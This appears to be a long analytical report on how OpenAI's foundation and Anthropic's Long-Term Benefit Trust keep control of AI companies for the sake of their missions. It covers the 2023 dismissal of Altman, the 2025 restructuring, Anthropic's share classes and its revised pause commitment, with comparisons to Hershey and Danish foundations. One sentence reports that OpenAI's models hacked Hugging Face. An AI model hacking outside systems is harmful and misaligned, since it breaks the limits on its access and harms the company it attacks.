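Elon Musk, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and others founded OpenAI in 2015 as a charity. It promised to advance digital intelligence for humanity's benefit, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". Donors funded the work, and the directors chose their own successors. Musk left the board in 2018. OpenAI attributes his departure to a possible conflict with his recruiting of AI staff for Tesla.

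The directors soon decided that donations would not pay for what they wanted to build. In 2019, to take $1 billion from Microsoft, they moved the business and all its staff into a new for-profit company controlled by the nonprofit. As Fried and Reiter describe it, investors and staff could earn up to a set multiple of their investment, and anything above that cap would go to the nonprofit. The company warned investors that they might lose everything and that it would be wise to treat their money "in the spirit of a donation". The mission statement no longer mentioned financial return.

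This could well have been adaptation by Schelling's test, because the directors had learned something new about what their purpose would cost. But only the directors had to agree to the change. They did not first need approval from the public, an owner or a regulator, though an attorney general could have challenged the change in court.

Microsoft invested another $10 billion within months of ChatGPT's release in November 2022. It came to hold 49 per cent of the for-profit company, but it had no seat on the nonprofit's board.

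### The dismissal of Sam Altman

On the morning of 17 November 2023, that board had six members. Altman was chief executive, Brockman was chair and Ilya Sutskever was chief scientist. The other three, Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley and Adam D'Angelo, came from outside the company. At noon, on a video call without Brockman, Sutskever and the three outside directors told Altman that he was no longer chief executive or a director. Microsoft had a few minutes' notice. The board's public statement said that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with it, but gave no examples. Brockman resigned in protest.

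The reasons for Altman's dismissal are still disputed. Fried and Reiter cite press reports that some directors thought he was releasing products too fast and telling them too little. The board had learned of ChatGPT's release only afterwards. Altman had also clashed with Toner over a research paper that criticised OpenAI's approach to safety and praised Anthropic's. Fried and Reiter accept that the directors may simply have disliked him, so they may not have dismissed him to defend the mission.

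Microsoft, the investment firm Thrive Capital and OpenAI's senior managers pressed the board to take Altman back. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told the directors that it "cannot be your duty to allow the company to die". One director answered that destroying the company could be consistent with the board's mission. On 19 November the directors named a new interim chief executive, Emmett Shear, and told staff that they stood by their decision. Microsoft then announced that it would hire Altman and Brockman to lead a research team.

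The next day about 700 of OpenAI's 770 employees signed a letter threatening to join them at Microsoft unless the board resigned and Altman returned. Sutskever signed too, and publicly said he regretted his part in the dismissal. On 22 November the board gave in and agreed to Altman's return. D'Angelo was the only director who kept his seat. Microsoft gained the right to send an observer to board meetings, and Altman rejoined the board the following March.

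No court or shareholder vote forced the directors to reverse the dismissal. They could have refused, but they would have controlled a company with hardly any staff. The Hershey trustees' votes gave them power over factories and brands, which employees could not take with them if they left. OpenAI's most valuable asset was its researchers, and Microsoft was ready to employ them. Microsoft could therefore defeat the mission just by offering jobs, without having to buy shares as the bidder does in Hart and Zingales's model.

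*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* calls such people "superstakeholders", meaning staff and suppliers with a large interest in a start-up's future profits. It argues that OpenAI protected its mission from ordinary shareholders but not from these groups. That describes the balance of power well, though it is less certain that the 700 signatories were motivated by money. They may have trusted Altman, or resented a board that told them so little.

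Fried and Reiter consider the episode a second case of "double trouble", after Ben & Jerry's. They argue that the directors endangered the investors and also weakened safety, as the directors understood it, because Altman stayed while Sutskever and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, eventually left to start rival ventures. The danger to investors was real, though they did not lose the company. The claim about safety is weaker, because Sutskever and Murati had both signed the letter asking for Altman's return, so the dismissal can explain only part of why they later left.

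### The plan to end the nonprofit's control

In December 2024 OpenAI said it wanted "conventional equity and less structural bespokeness". Under its plan, the for-profit arm would become a public benefit corporation with no cap on returns, and the nonprofit would keep a significant stake but lose control. Fried and Reiter report that the Japanese investor SoftBank had made new funding conditional on removing the cap. As they describe it, the condition did not require the nonprofit to give up control.

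The attorneys general were the main obstacle. Delaware's Kathy Jennings had opened a review that October because OpenAI is incorporated there, and California's Rob Bonta investigated because it operates there. In May 2025 OpenAI announced a new plan that kept the nonprofit in control but still removed the cap. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) credits "engagement and prompting" by the two offices. As in the Hershey case, where an attorney general also intervened, a mission body was kept from giving up control. At OpenAI, though, the attorneys general were defending the charity's stated purpose, and they succeeded without a court order.

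### The terms of October 2025

OpenAI completed its restructuring on 28 October 2025. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation and received 26 per cent of the new company, OpenAI Group PBC, and a warrant for more shares if the company's value reaches a set level. Microsoft held 27 per cent, and other investors and staff held 47 per cent.

The foundation's control comes from a special class of shares, Class N, not from its 26 per cent stake. The charter and OpenAI's agreement with California's attorney general (California Department of Justice, 2025) divide the main decisions as follows.

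| Decision | Who has the last word |
|---|---|
| Appointing the company's directors | The foundation alone |
| Removing directors | The foundation; holders of two-thirds of the other shares' votes can also remove up to a third of the board in any 12 months |
| Changing the mission, selling the company or creating new voting shares for directors' elections (with an exception for some shares issued in acquisitions) | The company needs the foundation's written approval |
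| Releasing a model | The company, but the foundation's safety committee can stop it |
| Giving up the Class N shares | The foundation's board |

The outside shareholders' power of removal is weak. If their votes matched their stakes in October 2025, Microsoft alone had

27 ÷ 74 ≈ 36 per cent

of them, so the other holders could not reach two-thirds without it. The foundation could also immediately replace anyone they removed. Investors have no override clause to get rid of the foundation itself, unlike those at Anthropic.

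Delaware's ordinary PBC law lets directors weigh profit against the public benefit more or less as they like. OpenAI's charter is much stricter on "safety and security issues", where directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. The charter also protects directors from liability for obeying this rule. The attorneys general define "safety and security issues" to include every decision of the foundation's Safety and Security Committee, so the committee can bring a matter under the rule by taking it up.

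The committee can require changes to a model or halt its release, even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release. This power is more precisely defined than the "primary responsibility" for the mission that the Ben & Jerry's directors had. The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, cannot be a director of the company, but he can attend its board meetings and must receive the same information as its directors.

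A separate contract gives the committee its approval right. OpenAI has to send this contract to California's attorney general but does not have to publish it. According to Fried and Reiter, the committee's new powers rest on those it held before the reorganisation, and the exact details of those earlier powers are not public either.

The charter's mission clause is looser than its safety clause. It commits the company to ensuring that artificial general intelligence, roughly AI as capable as people across most tasks, "benefits all of humanity", but says that the company "may" support efforts to develop the technology safely. The 2019 mission called for AI that "is safe".

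### What the attorneys general can do

Under the California agreement, the company must publish a report on its mission at least once a year, and members of the foundation's board must be available to meet the attorney general's staff twice a year. The company must also give the foundation free access to its research, models and employees if the foundation reasonably needs them. OpenAI and the attorney general can end the agreement only by mutual written consent.

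The foundation must give the attorney general 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control, a new mission or a reduction in its Class N rights. The attorney general can hire experts to examine the proposal at the foundation's expense. But the foundation does not need the attorney general's consent, so to stop a change, California would have to persuade a court, probably on short notice. In Denmark, a foundation cannot change its purpose until a government agency approves.

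This matters because, under the agreement, the foundation's board decides whether to give up its Class N shares. The directors would still have to act for the mission, and an attorney general could sue if they didn't. But OpenAI has already proposed ending the nonprofit's control once, when the nonprofit's board was self-perpetuating, so the board's independence doesn't guarantee that it will want to keep its power.

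California also had local interests in the negotiations. The agreement opens with several paragraphs on the jobs and tax revenue OpenAI brings to the state, and the 21-day rule covers moving its headquarters elsewhere. The California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025) lists OpenAI's commitment to stay in California alongside its commitment to safety. Unlike the concern for jobs in the town of Hershey in 2002, these interests don't seem to have displaced the charity's purpose. Still, an official who answers to Californian voters has more reason to act if OpenAI leaves the state than if it stays and neglects its mission to benefit humanity.

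### The claim to future profits

Critics object to the loss of the profit cap as well as to the weakness of the nonprofit's control. Under the old structure, the nonprofit was entitled to all profits above the cap. It now owns about a quarter of the company, whatever the company earns.

This simplified example of the trade leaves out the warrant and any shares issued later. Suppose the caps would have let investors and staff take $1 trillion in total.

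| Total paid out by the company | Nonprofit's share with the cap | Foundation's share at 26% |
|---|---|---|
| $500 billion | $0 | $130 billion |
| $1 trillion | $0 | $260 billion |
| $5 trillion | $4 trillion | $1.3 trillion |

If V is the total payout and C is the most that investors and staff could take, the two arrangements give the nonprofit the same amount when

V − C = 0.26V, so V ≈ 1.35C.

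The foundation gains from the change below that point and loses above it. The nonprofit therefore exchanged a claim that would have paid off if OpenAI became enormously successful for one that also pays off if its success is more ordinary. The critics have a good point here, because the cap was designed for enormous success. If AI one day produces a very large share of the world's income, the old structure would have sent most of OpenAI's part of it to a charity.

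OpenAI can reply that an uncapped company can raise more money and is more likely to succeed. The attorneys general also reviewed the price. Delaware hired the investment bank Moelis to analyse the deal, and California made its consent depend on the terms being financially fair or reasonable to the nonprofit. These steps give the nonprofit some protection against being underpaid for its claim, but a fair price does not preserve the promise that came with the claim.

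EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026) gives the foundation's holdings at the end of 2025 as $140.2 billion in shares and $26.8 billion in rights to more. The New York Times called it the largest charity in the United States, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). It gave away about $41 million in 2025, around 0.02 per cent of its holdings. Critics of the Hershey Trust made much the same complaint about low giving, but they had decades of figures. The OpenAI Foundation had held its new shares for only two months by the end of 2025, and shares in an unlisted company are hard to sell, so later years will be a fairer guide.

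### The first year

Nine of the foundation's 11 directors also sit on the company's board. *OpenAI Report Card*, a set of grades that critics published a year after the deal, finds that OpenAI met the minimum requirements for nonprofit control, "but not the intent". The agreement gave OpenAI a year to have a second director who, like Kolter, served only on the foundation's board. The foundation appointed Paul Christiano, a prominent AI safety researcher, on 9 September 2026, about six weeks before the deadline.

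Critics suspect the appointment was a public relations move, since it came soon after the news that OpenAI's models had hacked the AI company Hugging Face. They may be right, but a board that wanted only good publicity could have chosen someone less demanding. But two of 11 members cannot outvote the rest. The directors who sit on both boards are also, in effect, supervising themselves. Altman is one of these directors, so he helps choose the people who appoint the board he reports to. Danish law forbids a company's managers to appoint members of the foundation that owns it.

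In October OpenAI fired three safety researchers for what it called a "breach of trust". According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the three accused the company of putting its corporate interests before safety. OpenAI denied that the dismissals were related to safety concerns or speaking out, and said the three had broken its rules on sensitive information. The public accounts don't establish who is right. An independent mission body could be useful in a dispute like this, because both the company and the researchers have an interest in the answer.

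The safety committee's conduct would be the best evidence of whether the foundation uses its power. If the committee halted a release even though doing so significantly hurt the company, that would be strong evidence that the foundation does. If it never halts one, OpenAI's managers may have fixed every problem first, or the committee may have been too lenient, and outsiders would need to know its reasons to tell which.

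### Musk v. OpenAI

Musk tried to enforce the original promise in court. He sued in early 2024, claiming that Altman and Brockman had broken a founding agreement. He dropped that case in June and filed a similar one in August. He wanted to remove Altman and undo the conversion to a for-profit business. In *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*, Tabios (2026) puts the claim at $150 billion.

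In May 2026 a federal jury found that Musk had sued too late, and the judge dismissed the case. The verdict removed a large threat to the new structure but did not decide whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission. Most of the Ben & Jerry's claims also failed before anyone ruled on the underlying promise.

Musk was in one respect the sort of enforcer Schelling thought a commitment needs, because he was a founder and early donor willing to pay for years of litigation. But he also owned a competitor, xAI, which had quietly dropped its own benefit corporation status. The time limit for suing is a more general problem. OpenAI changed in stages over a decade, and each stage looked modest beside the next. Someone who waits until the drift is obvious may find that the deadline for challenging its early steps has passed.

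### A stock market listing

OpenAI announced in June 2026 that it had confidentially filed for a stock market listing. O'Brien (2026), in *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO*, reports that investors valued the company at $852 billion and that it was still losing money. He quotes an analyst who saw few sources besides a listing for the capital OpenAI needs.

OpenAI will not go public this year. In late June, *OpenAI may delay its IPO to 2027 to chase $1tn* (Dina, 2026) reported that Altman was holding out for a valuation of $1 trillion. In September, according to *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year* (Ma, 2026), Altman instead said that OpenAI had work to do on safety and alignment, and that this would be an "ill-advised moment" to list. Both reasons may be true. But if OpenAI also expected waiting to raise its valuation, the delay is poor evidence that it gave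 up money for its mission.

A stock market listing would make it easier for shareholders to sue over how the company balances profit and public benefit. At a valuation of $852 billion, shareholders in an unlisted PBC must together hold about $17 billion of stock to bring such a case. Once the company is listed, they would need only $2 million. The charter would still protect directors who put safety first.

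The foundation could also sell its whole stake and still choose the board, because its control depends on the Class N shares. Bracy (2026) argues in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status* that the securities regulator should look into this. Investors would have reason to worry about directors chosen by a body with no money in the company. But a sale might be better for the mission, because the foundation could spend the proceeds without depending on OpenAI's profits. The trust that controls Bosch is in a similar position, with votes but almost no claim to dividends.

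### Too little power or too much

The critics' case is mainly about how the foundation will behave. Robert Weissman of the campaign group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the foundation's control is "illusory", because he saw no sign that the nonprofit had ever made the business follow its values. The dismissal of Altman is an obvious counterexample if the directors did it for the mission, but the outcome supports Weissman's argument, because the people who tried to impose their values lost their seats.

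Supporters point to the foundation's legal rights, which are much stronger than OpenAI first proposed. *Senator Coons statement on Delaware agreement with OpenAI* (Office of Senator Chris Coons, 2025) welcomes a deal that keeps a nonprofit in control and gives the company "the flexibility it needs to compete". Jennings likewise called OpenAI one of the world's largest nonprofits. The foundation's money and rights are real, but the company also needs partners who want a return. Its promise to buy another $250 billion of computing from Microsoft, which Fortune (2025) reported on the day the deal closed, shows this need.

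Fried and Reiter have the opposite worry and argue that the 2025 structure keeps nearly everything that made the 2023 crisis possible. The guardians still choose their own successors, investors still cannot remove them, and the committee could veto a large part of the business because so many AI projects raise safety questions. Critics see the overlap between the boards as a conflict of interest, but to Fried and Reiter it looks like guardians running the company directly.

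Yet they doubt another such crisis will come soon. They expect the new directors to be more cautious than the old ones, partly because whoever chose them presumably wanted that. If OpenAI held back a product, its engineers could take the idea elsewhere, and rivals might release something similar anyway. The foundation also profits when the company does. Critics give largely the same reasons for expecting the guardians to do too little, so the two sides disagree less about what the foundation will probably do than about which failure to worry about.

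The events of 2023 give the critics more support on this point. The old board had nearly complete legal authority, but it held out for only five days against the staff and Microsoft. Fried and Reiter are right that the attempt was dangerous for investors, but much of the danger came from dismissing a popular chief executive, which gave almost everyone at the company a reason to leave at once. Delaying a single model is a smaller step, and the committee now has an explicit right to take it. It is much harder to predict whether the committee would stand by that decision while a competitor released a similar model.

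## Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust elects most of the company's directors and otherwise gives advice. Its role is narrower than that of OpenAI's foundation, which appoints all of OpenAI's directors and can stop the release of a model. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, is a Delaware public benefit corporation whose charter commits it to developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity. Delaware law lets directors decide how to weigh that commitment against profit, so it matters a great deal who elects them.

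### The design of 2023

The trust is a purpose trust, like the one that holds Patagonia's votes. It has up to five trustees, who have no shares in the company, serve one-year terms and elect their own successors. Anthropic created Class T stock for the trust, which pays no dividends and serves only to elect and remove directors. The trust gained this right in stages and was to elect a majority of the board by 2027.

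The trustees have no other direct control over the company. Popular AI (2026) points out in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* that Anthropic expressly denies them any authority over daily management or strategy. The company must, however, notify them before certain steps, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model or a majority of its shares. In *Anthropic's corporate structure*, loops (2026), a pseudonymous writer on the forum LessWrong, presumes that this notice gives the trust time to act through its directors.

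The trust agreement lets the company enforce the trust, along with groups of stockholders who have owned enough of the company for long enough. At Hershey, the attorney general enforced the trust. Some of those who can sue Anthropic's trustees are therefore the people the trustees are supposed to restrain. That risk is limited, because a stockholder would need to show that the trustees had broken the trust's rules, and disliking their choice of director would not be enough. But no published term lets anyone sue on humanity's behalf if the trustees neglect its interests.

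### The override clause

Stockholders can also change the trust without going to court. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), an article by lawyers who worked on the design, describes more than one way to amend it, including a vote by a supermajority of stockholders that does not need the trustees' consent. The lawyers call this "a kind of failsafe" that protects stockholders from the trustees. The required supermajority grows over time because experience with the trust will accumulate and the need for commitment increases as the technology becomes more powerful.

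That is a sensible way to build a commitment device, because founders who are unsure whether a new institution will work can keep an exit open at first and narrow it later. Delaware's legislature did the reverse when it made benefit corporation status easier to leave.

The clause also drew the main early criticism of the trust. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a 2024 forum post, criticized Anthropic for not publishing the trust's details or showing that the trust could do anything stockholders disliked. In early October 2026 the agreement was still private, but the company's certificate of incorporation was available, and loops found no override in it. The certificate allows Class T stock to be converted into ordinary shares only if the trust agrees. The override must therefore be in the private agreement.

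How much protection the trust has depends on the size of the supermajority. If a change needs T per cent of the shares, its opponents can block it by holding more than

100 − T per cent.

At a threshold of 75 per cent they need more than 25 per cent, and at 85 per cent they need more than 15. In early 2026 each of Anthropic's seven founders held just under 2 per cent of the company, so together they had

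7 × just under 2% = just under 14%.

At a threshold of 85 per cent, the seven could not have blocked a change alone. They would have needed allies with a little over 1 per cent, perhaps a group of employees or one friendly investor. An investor who wanted to abolish the trust would have had to win over nearly all the other shareholders.

This calculation counts every share. If the rule counts only voting shares, the founders' percentage was higher, because some investors held non-voting shares. If more than about 8 per cent of all shares were non-voting, the founders would have held more than 15 per cent of the votes.

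Fried and Reiter warn about guardians whom nobody can remove. Fortune (2026) reports their point that a supermajority of investors can end Anthropic's trust and remove the directors it chose. They see this clause as a real difference between Anthropic and OpenAI. Fried told the magazine that the Ben & Jerry's contract, which had no such clause, was "an ill-considered arrangement".

A high threshold protects the trust from a few impatient funds, but much less in a crisis like the one at OpenAI in 2023, when almost all the staff and the largest investor turned against the board within days. Trustees who had just made an unpopular decision for safety reasons could face the same nearly unanimous opposition.

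### A majority for five weeks

The trust was slow to use its power to appoint directors. Under a schedule quoted in the discussion of *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, it could fill one of the board's five seats in the first half of 2024, two from that July and three from November. It filled its second seat only in May 2025, with Reed Hastings, co-founder of Netflix. It reached a majority on 14 April 2026, about 17 months after the schedule allowed, by appointing Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug maker Novartis.

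By then the board had grown to seven. The trust had chosen Narasimhan, Hastings, the software executive Jay Kreps and Chris Liddell, a former official in Donald Trump's White House. Stockholders had elected the other three: the founders Dario and Daniela Amodei and the investor Yasmin Razavi.

Kreps resigned on 22 May, ending the trust's majority after a little over five weeks. His departure left three directors on each side, and the certificate lets the chief executive, Dario Amodei, break a tie. loops noted that the seat was still empty on 7 October and wrote that the trust "should really get on filling" it.

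No public evidence suggests that Anthropic obstructed these appointments. The trustees may have been choosy, since few people are both qualified to oversee such a company and free of conflicting interests. But a vacant seat favors management, because management wins tied votes. Anthropic's trustees went without their majority for months because they left a seat vacant, whereas the independent directors of Ben & Jerry's lost theirs because the owner forced them out.

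The trust has recently been quicker to replace its own members. Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the Federal Reserve, joined in June 2026, and the Harvard physicist Christopher Stubbs joined in October. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) lists the other two members as Neil "Buddy" Shah, who chairs the trust and runs a global health organisation, and Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank. That left one of the five places open.

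The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) that the trust "continues to look like a good governance body, not an AI safety body". The criticism is fair as far as the members' careers go. Anthropic lists AI safety first among the expertise it wants in trustees, yet none of the four built their reputation in it, while OpenAI's foundation recently appointed a prominent safety researcher. The two directors on the safety and risk committee of Anthropic's board, Narasimhan and Liddell, are not AI researchers either. However, a former central banker knows better than most how an independent body resists pressure to relax, and a drug company's chief executive has experience of products that regulators can keep off the market.

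### No recorded conflict

No public account describes the trustees removing a director, blocking a decision or openly disagreeing with the company. The trustees and managers may want the same things, the trustees may have persuaded the managers in private, or they may have avoided fights they expected to lose. An outsider could not tell these explanations apart. The board of Ben & Jerry's also had two fairly quiet decades, and its weakness showed only when it wanted something the company's owner strongly opposed.

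Anthropic refused to drop contract terms that barred the US military from using Claude for autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance, and the government designated it a supply-chain risk. *The Trust*, an anonymous blog post, treats this as a test that confirmed the narrow promise, but notes that Anthropic had never refused military work in general. The refusal is good evidence that the company will sometimes give up business for its stated values, but it isn't evidence about the Long-Term Benefit Trust because nothing published shows that the trustees had any part in it.

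### The promise to pause

The February 2026 revision of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is a better place to look for the trust's influence, because it loosened an earlier commitment. Anthropic had promised to pause if its models were about to become too capable for its safeguards, and the revision dropped that promise for cases where rivals had comparable models.

Anthropic argues that if a careful developer pauses while others continue, the least careful ones set the pace, and the developer that paused can no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. On this view, the old promise might have made the world less safe. Anthropic could add that admitting this in advance is more honest than leaving in place a pledge it expected to break.

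The argument is reasonable, but accepting it removes most of the promise. Several companies are near the front of AI development, so a rival will usually have a comparable model. The pledge then applies mainly when Anthropic is well ahead, which is when a pause would harm it least. Every other leading developer can make the same argument about Anthropic. Anthropic also decides for itself whether a rival's model is comparable. Critics had complained for years that the company never explained how it would decide to stop, and the new condition adds another judgement that it can make in its own favour.

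A commitment that ended only when rivals refused to pause would have been harder to escape, because Anthropic would first have had to ask them. It has since moved partway toward this by calling for an industry-wide slowdown. But Mowshowitz concludes from its listing documents that it will not slow down alone. By his account, the company will accept outside evaluators in its offices and wants the remaining measures to apply to everyone. He also finds that Anthropic's core business plan is to have AI improve AI, and that it tells investors it will lose to its rivals if this plan fails. A pause would therefore be extremely expensive for the company.

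No ownership rule prevented the revision. The promise was in a company policy, not in the charter or the trust agreement. The policy required the board to approve changes after consulting the trust, so the trustees could advise against the revision but not prevent it. Stockholders did not have to vote. The trust had not yet obtained its majority on the board, though directors it had chosen might well have agreed with the change.

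Investors could still have had influence without a vote. In the 2024 discussion of *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, one commenter argued that a pause of months or years would amount to leaving the race, and that Google and Amazon would not have invested if staff or trustees could cause one. Another replied that the investors might have thought a pause unlikely, or accepted some risk of losing everything. The reply is at least as plausible, since investors in new companies often take such risks. No public evidence shows that either investor asked for the change in 2026.

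According to *The Filing*, published on thesythesis.ai, the trustees can request an outside review of Anthropic's risk reports. A critical review could embarrass Anthropic and give directors a reason to act, but it would not restore the promise to pause. Anthropic could have protected that promise better by writing it into the charter and requiring the trust's approval for any change.

### The listing of November 2026

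Anthropic filed to go public on 26 October 2026, and its shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November. The offering raised $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026), and Scripps News' *Anthropic begins trading as a $1.5 trillion company in the biggest IPO* (2026) describes it as the largest ever. The shares closed that day at just over $97, which was 17 per cent above the offer price according to Stan's *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (2026).

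The company calls its structure "novel" in Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which sets out five classes of stock.

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Share in profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the founders and other investors | One per share, but never more than 49.9% in total | Yes |
| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires them | Yes |
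| T (one share) | The trust | Elects and removes a majority of the directors | No |
| F (one share) | A company belonging to the seven founders | 50.1% on general matters, including the election of the other directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters only | No |

The founders' Class F percentages and the trust's Class T majority apply to different votes. The founders cannot use their 50.1 per cent to choose the trust's directors, and the trust cannot vote on general shareholder business. Together, the founders and the trust elect the whole board. Anthropic warns that holders of Class A shares will generally not affect the outcome of any vote "regardless of how they vote".

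The founders' single share solved a problem that the earlier arithmetic would have made worse. They own about 240 million ordinary shares each. Anthropic put 846.8 million shares, about 5 per cent of the company, into a public benefit fund, which implies a total of roughly 17 billion. Each founder therefore has about

240 million ÷ 17 billion ≈ 1.4 per cent,

and the seven have about 10 per cent. (A few months earlier, Dina (2026), in *Anthropic plans supervoting shares for its founders*, had put Dario Amodei's stake at about 2 per cent.) The founders have also pledged to give away 80 per cent of their equity, which would leave them with around 2 per cent in total. Class F lets them do so without losing a vote, and Anthropic can issue new stock without diluting it.

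The founders can use this power only if a majority of them agree on how to vote the Class F share. Otherwise, its votes split in the same proportions as the Class A votes, so the other stockholders in effect decide. Four founders who agree can therefore carry any general vote while owning about 6 per cent of the company.

Class F disappears once fewer than three of the seven founders have remained at the company for 90 days. After that, Anthropic's directors will divide into three groups serving three-year terms, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report. New owners could then replace only about a third of the board in a year, even without the trust to stop them.

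For now, the bidder in Hart and Zingales's model would fail, because even if he bought every Class A share on the market, he would have less than half the votes. Class F also addresses the model's deeper problem, that scattered shareholders sell because their individual decisions make no difference, by giving the votes to founders who know that their decisions matter. The founders still have a financial interest in the outcome, since 240 million shares were worth about $23 billion on the first day of trading, and a fifth of that is well over $4 billion.

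The listing also made it easier for stockholders to sue over how the directors balance profit and mission, because it cut the required stake from about $30 billion to $2 million.

### Who can overrule the trust now

The founders' new votes also change who can remove the trust. If an amendment needs 85 per cent of the votes and the Class F share counts, the founders can block it alone, which they could not do in early 2026. Outside investors would then need the founders' agreement to remove the trust.

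But the founders can now help to overrule the Trust. Mowshowitz reads the filing as letting them do so together with the employees, which is probably the most important use of Class E. Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) had reported in September that the employees' shares would provide tie-breaking votes on some issues. On Mowshowitz's reading, the founders and employees now have a failsafe against the trustees, like the one investors got in 2023.

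There is a good case for this. Many of Anthropic's staff joined because they cared about its mission, and they may understand its technology better than trustees with other careers. A formal vote is also more orderly than the threat of mass resignation that made OpenAI's board give way. And a trust that nobody could overrule might make a terrible mistake.

The case against it is that founders and staff are the people most likely to need restraining. They build the models, own shares that rise when the company grows, and would lose most from a long pause. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* warns about such "superstakeholders". If the trust's directors dismissed Dario Amodei, he and the other founders would have half of what they needed to overrule the trust, and loyal employees could supply the rest. A trustee who knows this has reason to avoid such a dispute.

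Management also has some influence over how the board governs itself. Because the trust elects most of the directors, Nasdaq treats Anthropic as a "controlled company" and exempts it from the usual rule that only independent directors sit on the nominating and governance committee. KSL reports that Anthropic has used the exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on that committee, though the trust still chooses its own directors.

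If five of the founders leave, the Class F share ends and the trust, which will still elect most of the board, becomes the strongest single force in the company. By then, its trustees will have had years to appoint independent-minded directors, or to get used to deferring to the people they oversee.

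## Which features kept missions intact, and which of them AI developers can copy

The eight cases differ in seven features that could explain why some mission bodies kept their power and others lost it.

| Case | Who holds the votes | Outside investors | Who can amend the arrangement | Who appoints the chief executive and controls the budget | How specific the mission is | Conflict with profit | Who outside can enforce it |
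|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ben & Jerry's | The owner, which had promised to elect the independent directors' nominees | Yes, in the parent company | No override clause, but the owner changed the bylaws alone | The owner | Partly specific | High on political questions | Nobody for most of it; former directors can sue over seats and some payments |
| Hershey | The trust | Yes | A court | A board that the trust elects | Specific about the school; nothing on business conduct | Low | Pennsylvania's attorney general |
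| Danish foundations | The foundation | Yes at Novo Nordisk | The foundation's board, with a state agency's consent | A board that the foundation mostly elects | Usually to keep the company and fund good causes | Low | The Danish Business Authority |
| Steward-owned firms | A trust, a foundation or staff | None at Bosch or Patagonia; non-voting at Sharetribe | Varies; at Sharetribe a veto holder must agree | The stewards or a board they choose | Broad, apart from Zeiss's duties to staff | Mostly low | Sharetribe's veto holder, on ownership only |
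| Benefit corporations (Delaware) | Shareholders | Usually | A majority of the voting shares | A board that shareholders elect | The company's choice, often broad | Usually low | Nobody; only large shareholders can sue |
| B Corps and Danone | Shareholders | Yes at Etsy and Danone | Etsy could let its certificate lapse; Danone needs two-thirds of the votes | A board that shareholders elect | Detailed standards or targets | Low to moderate | B Lab or a French court can take away the label |
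| OpenAI | The foundation, for electing directors | Yes | The company, with the foundation's approval | A board that the foundation appoints | Very broad | Potentially severe | The attorneys general of California and Delaware |
| Anthropic | The trust for most directors; the founders for general matters | Yes | A supermajority of stockholders, and apparently the founders with the staff | A board that the trust mostly elects | Very broad | Potentially severe | Nobody on the public's behalf |

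The answers to the three questions about whether a mission lasted are just as uneven.

| Case | Did the mission body keep its power? | Did the company act on the mission when that cost money? | Did the result serve the mission's purpose? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ben & Jerry's | No | Sometimes, but the owner reversed the most expensive decision | Partly |
| Hershey | Yes, though officials stopped it from selling | Little tested | Yes for the school, though it was slow to admit more pupils |
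| Danish foundations | Yes at Novo Nordisk; unknown for many smaller ones | Little tested | Yes for research; unclear for business conduct |
| Steward-owned firms | Yes at Bosch and Patagonia; Zeiss's foundation lost its eastern works | Patagonia's owners gave up the profits; little evidence elsewhere | Mostly, with Zeiss's conduct under the Nazis the gravest exception |
| Benefit corporations | Most have no separate body | Little evidence | Unclear |
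| B Corps and Danone | Danone's committee did; Etsy dropped its certificate | Little evidence | Unclear |
| OpenAI | No in 2023; the foundation now has clearer rights | Disputed for 2023; no known test since | Too early to judge |
| Anthropic | So far, but with a board majority for only five weeks | Yes in its dispute with the US military, but it loosened its promise to pause | Too early to judge |

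Bodies set up to protect a company's mission have lasted longest when they hold the voting rights. The Hershey Trust, the Novo Nordisk Foundation and Bosch's industrial trust choose the people who run their companies, so they don't have to rely on an owner's promises, as the Ben & Jerry's directors did with Unilever. OpenAI's old board doesn't fit this explanation well, because it had complete legal control but agreed to reinstate Sam Altman within five days of firing him.

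There is also a less encouraging explanation. Wherever a mission body has held power for decades, its mission has rarely cost the company much.

### Owning a company for its money or for its conduct

*The Anatomy of Nonprofit Control of Business Enterprise* (Eldar and Ørberg, 2026) distinguishes income-generating companies, which a nonprofit owns for their income, from socially oriented companies, which it controls so that the business itself behaves in a certain way. Carlsberg sells beer much as other brewers do, and its foundation spends the dividends on science. Greyston Bakery, an American company, hires people who have struggled to find work, so switching to a more profitable hiring policy would defeat its purpose.

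Eldar and Ørberg think outside investors are a much greater danger to socially oriented companies than to income-generating ones. An income-generating company fails its purpose if the money never reaches the charity's beneficiaries, but a foundation and an investor who both want dividends will disagree mainly about timing. A socially oriented company fails if it stops doing the expensive work it was set up to do, and an investor in a bakery like Greyston would gain if the bakery hired whoever was cheapest to train.

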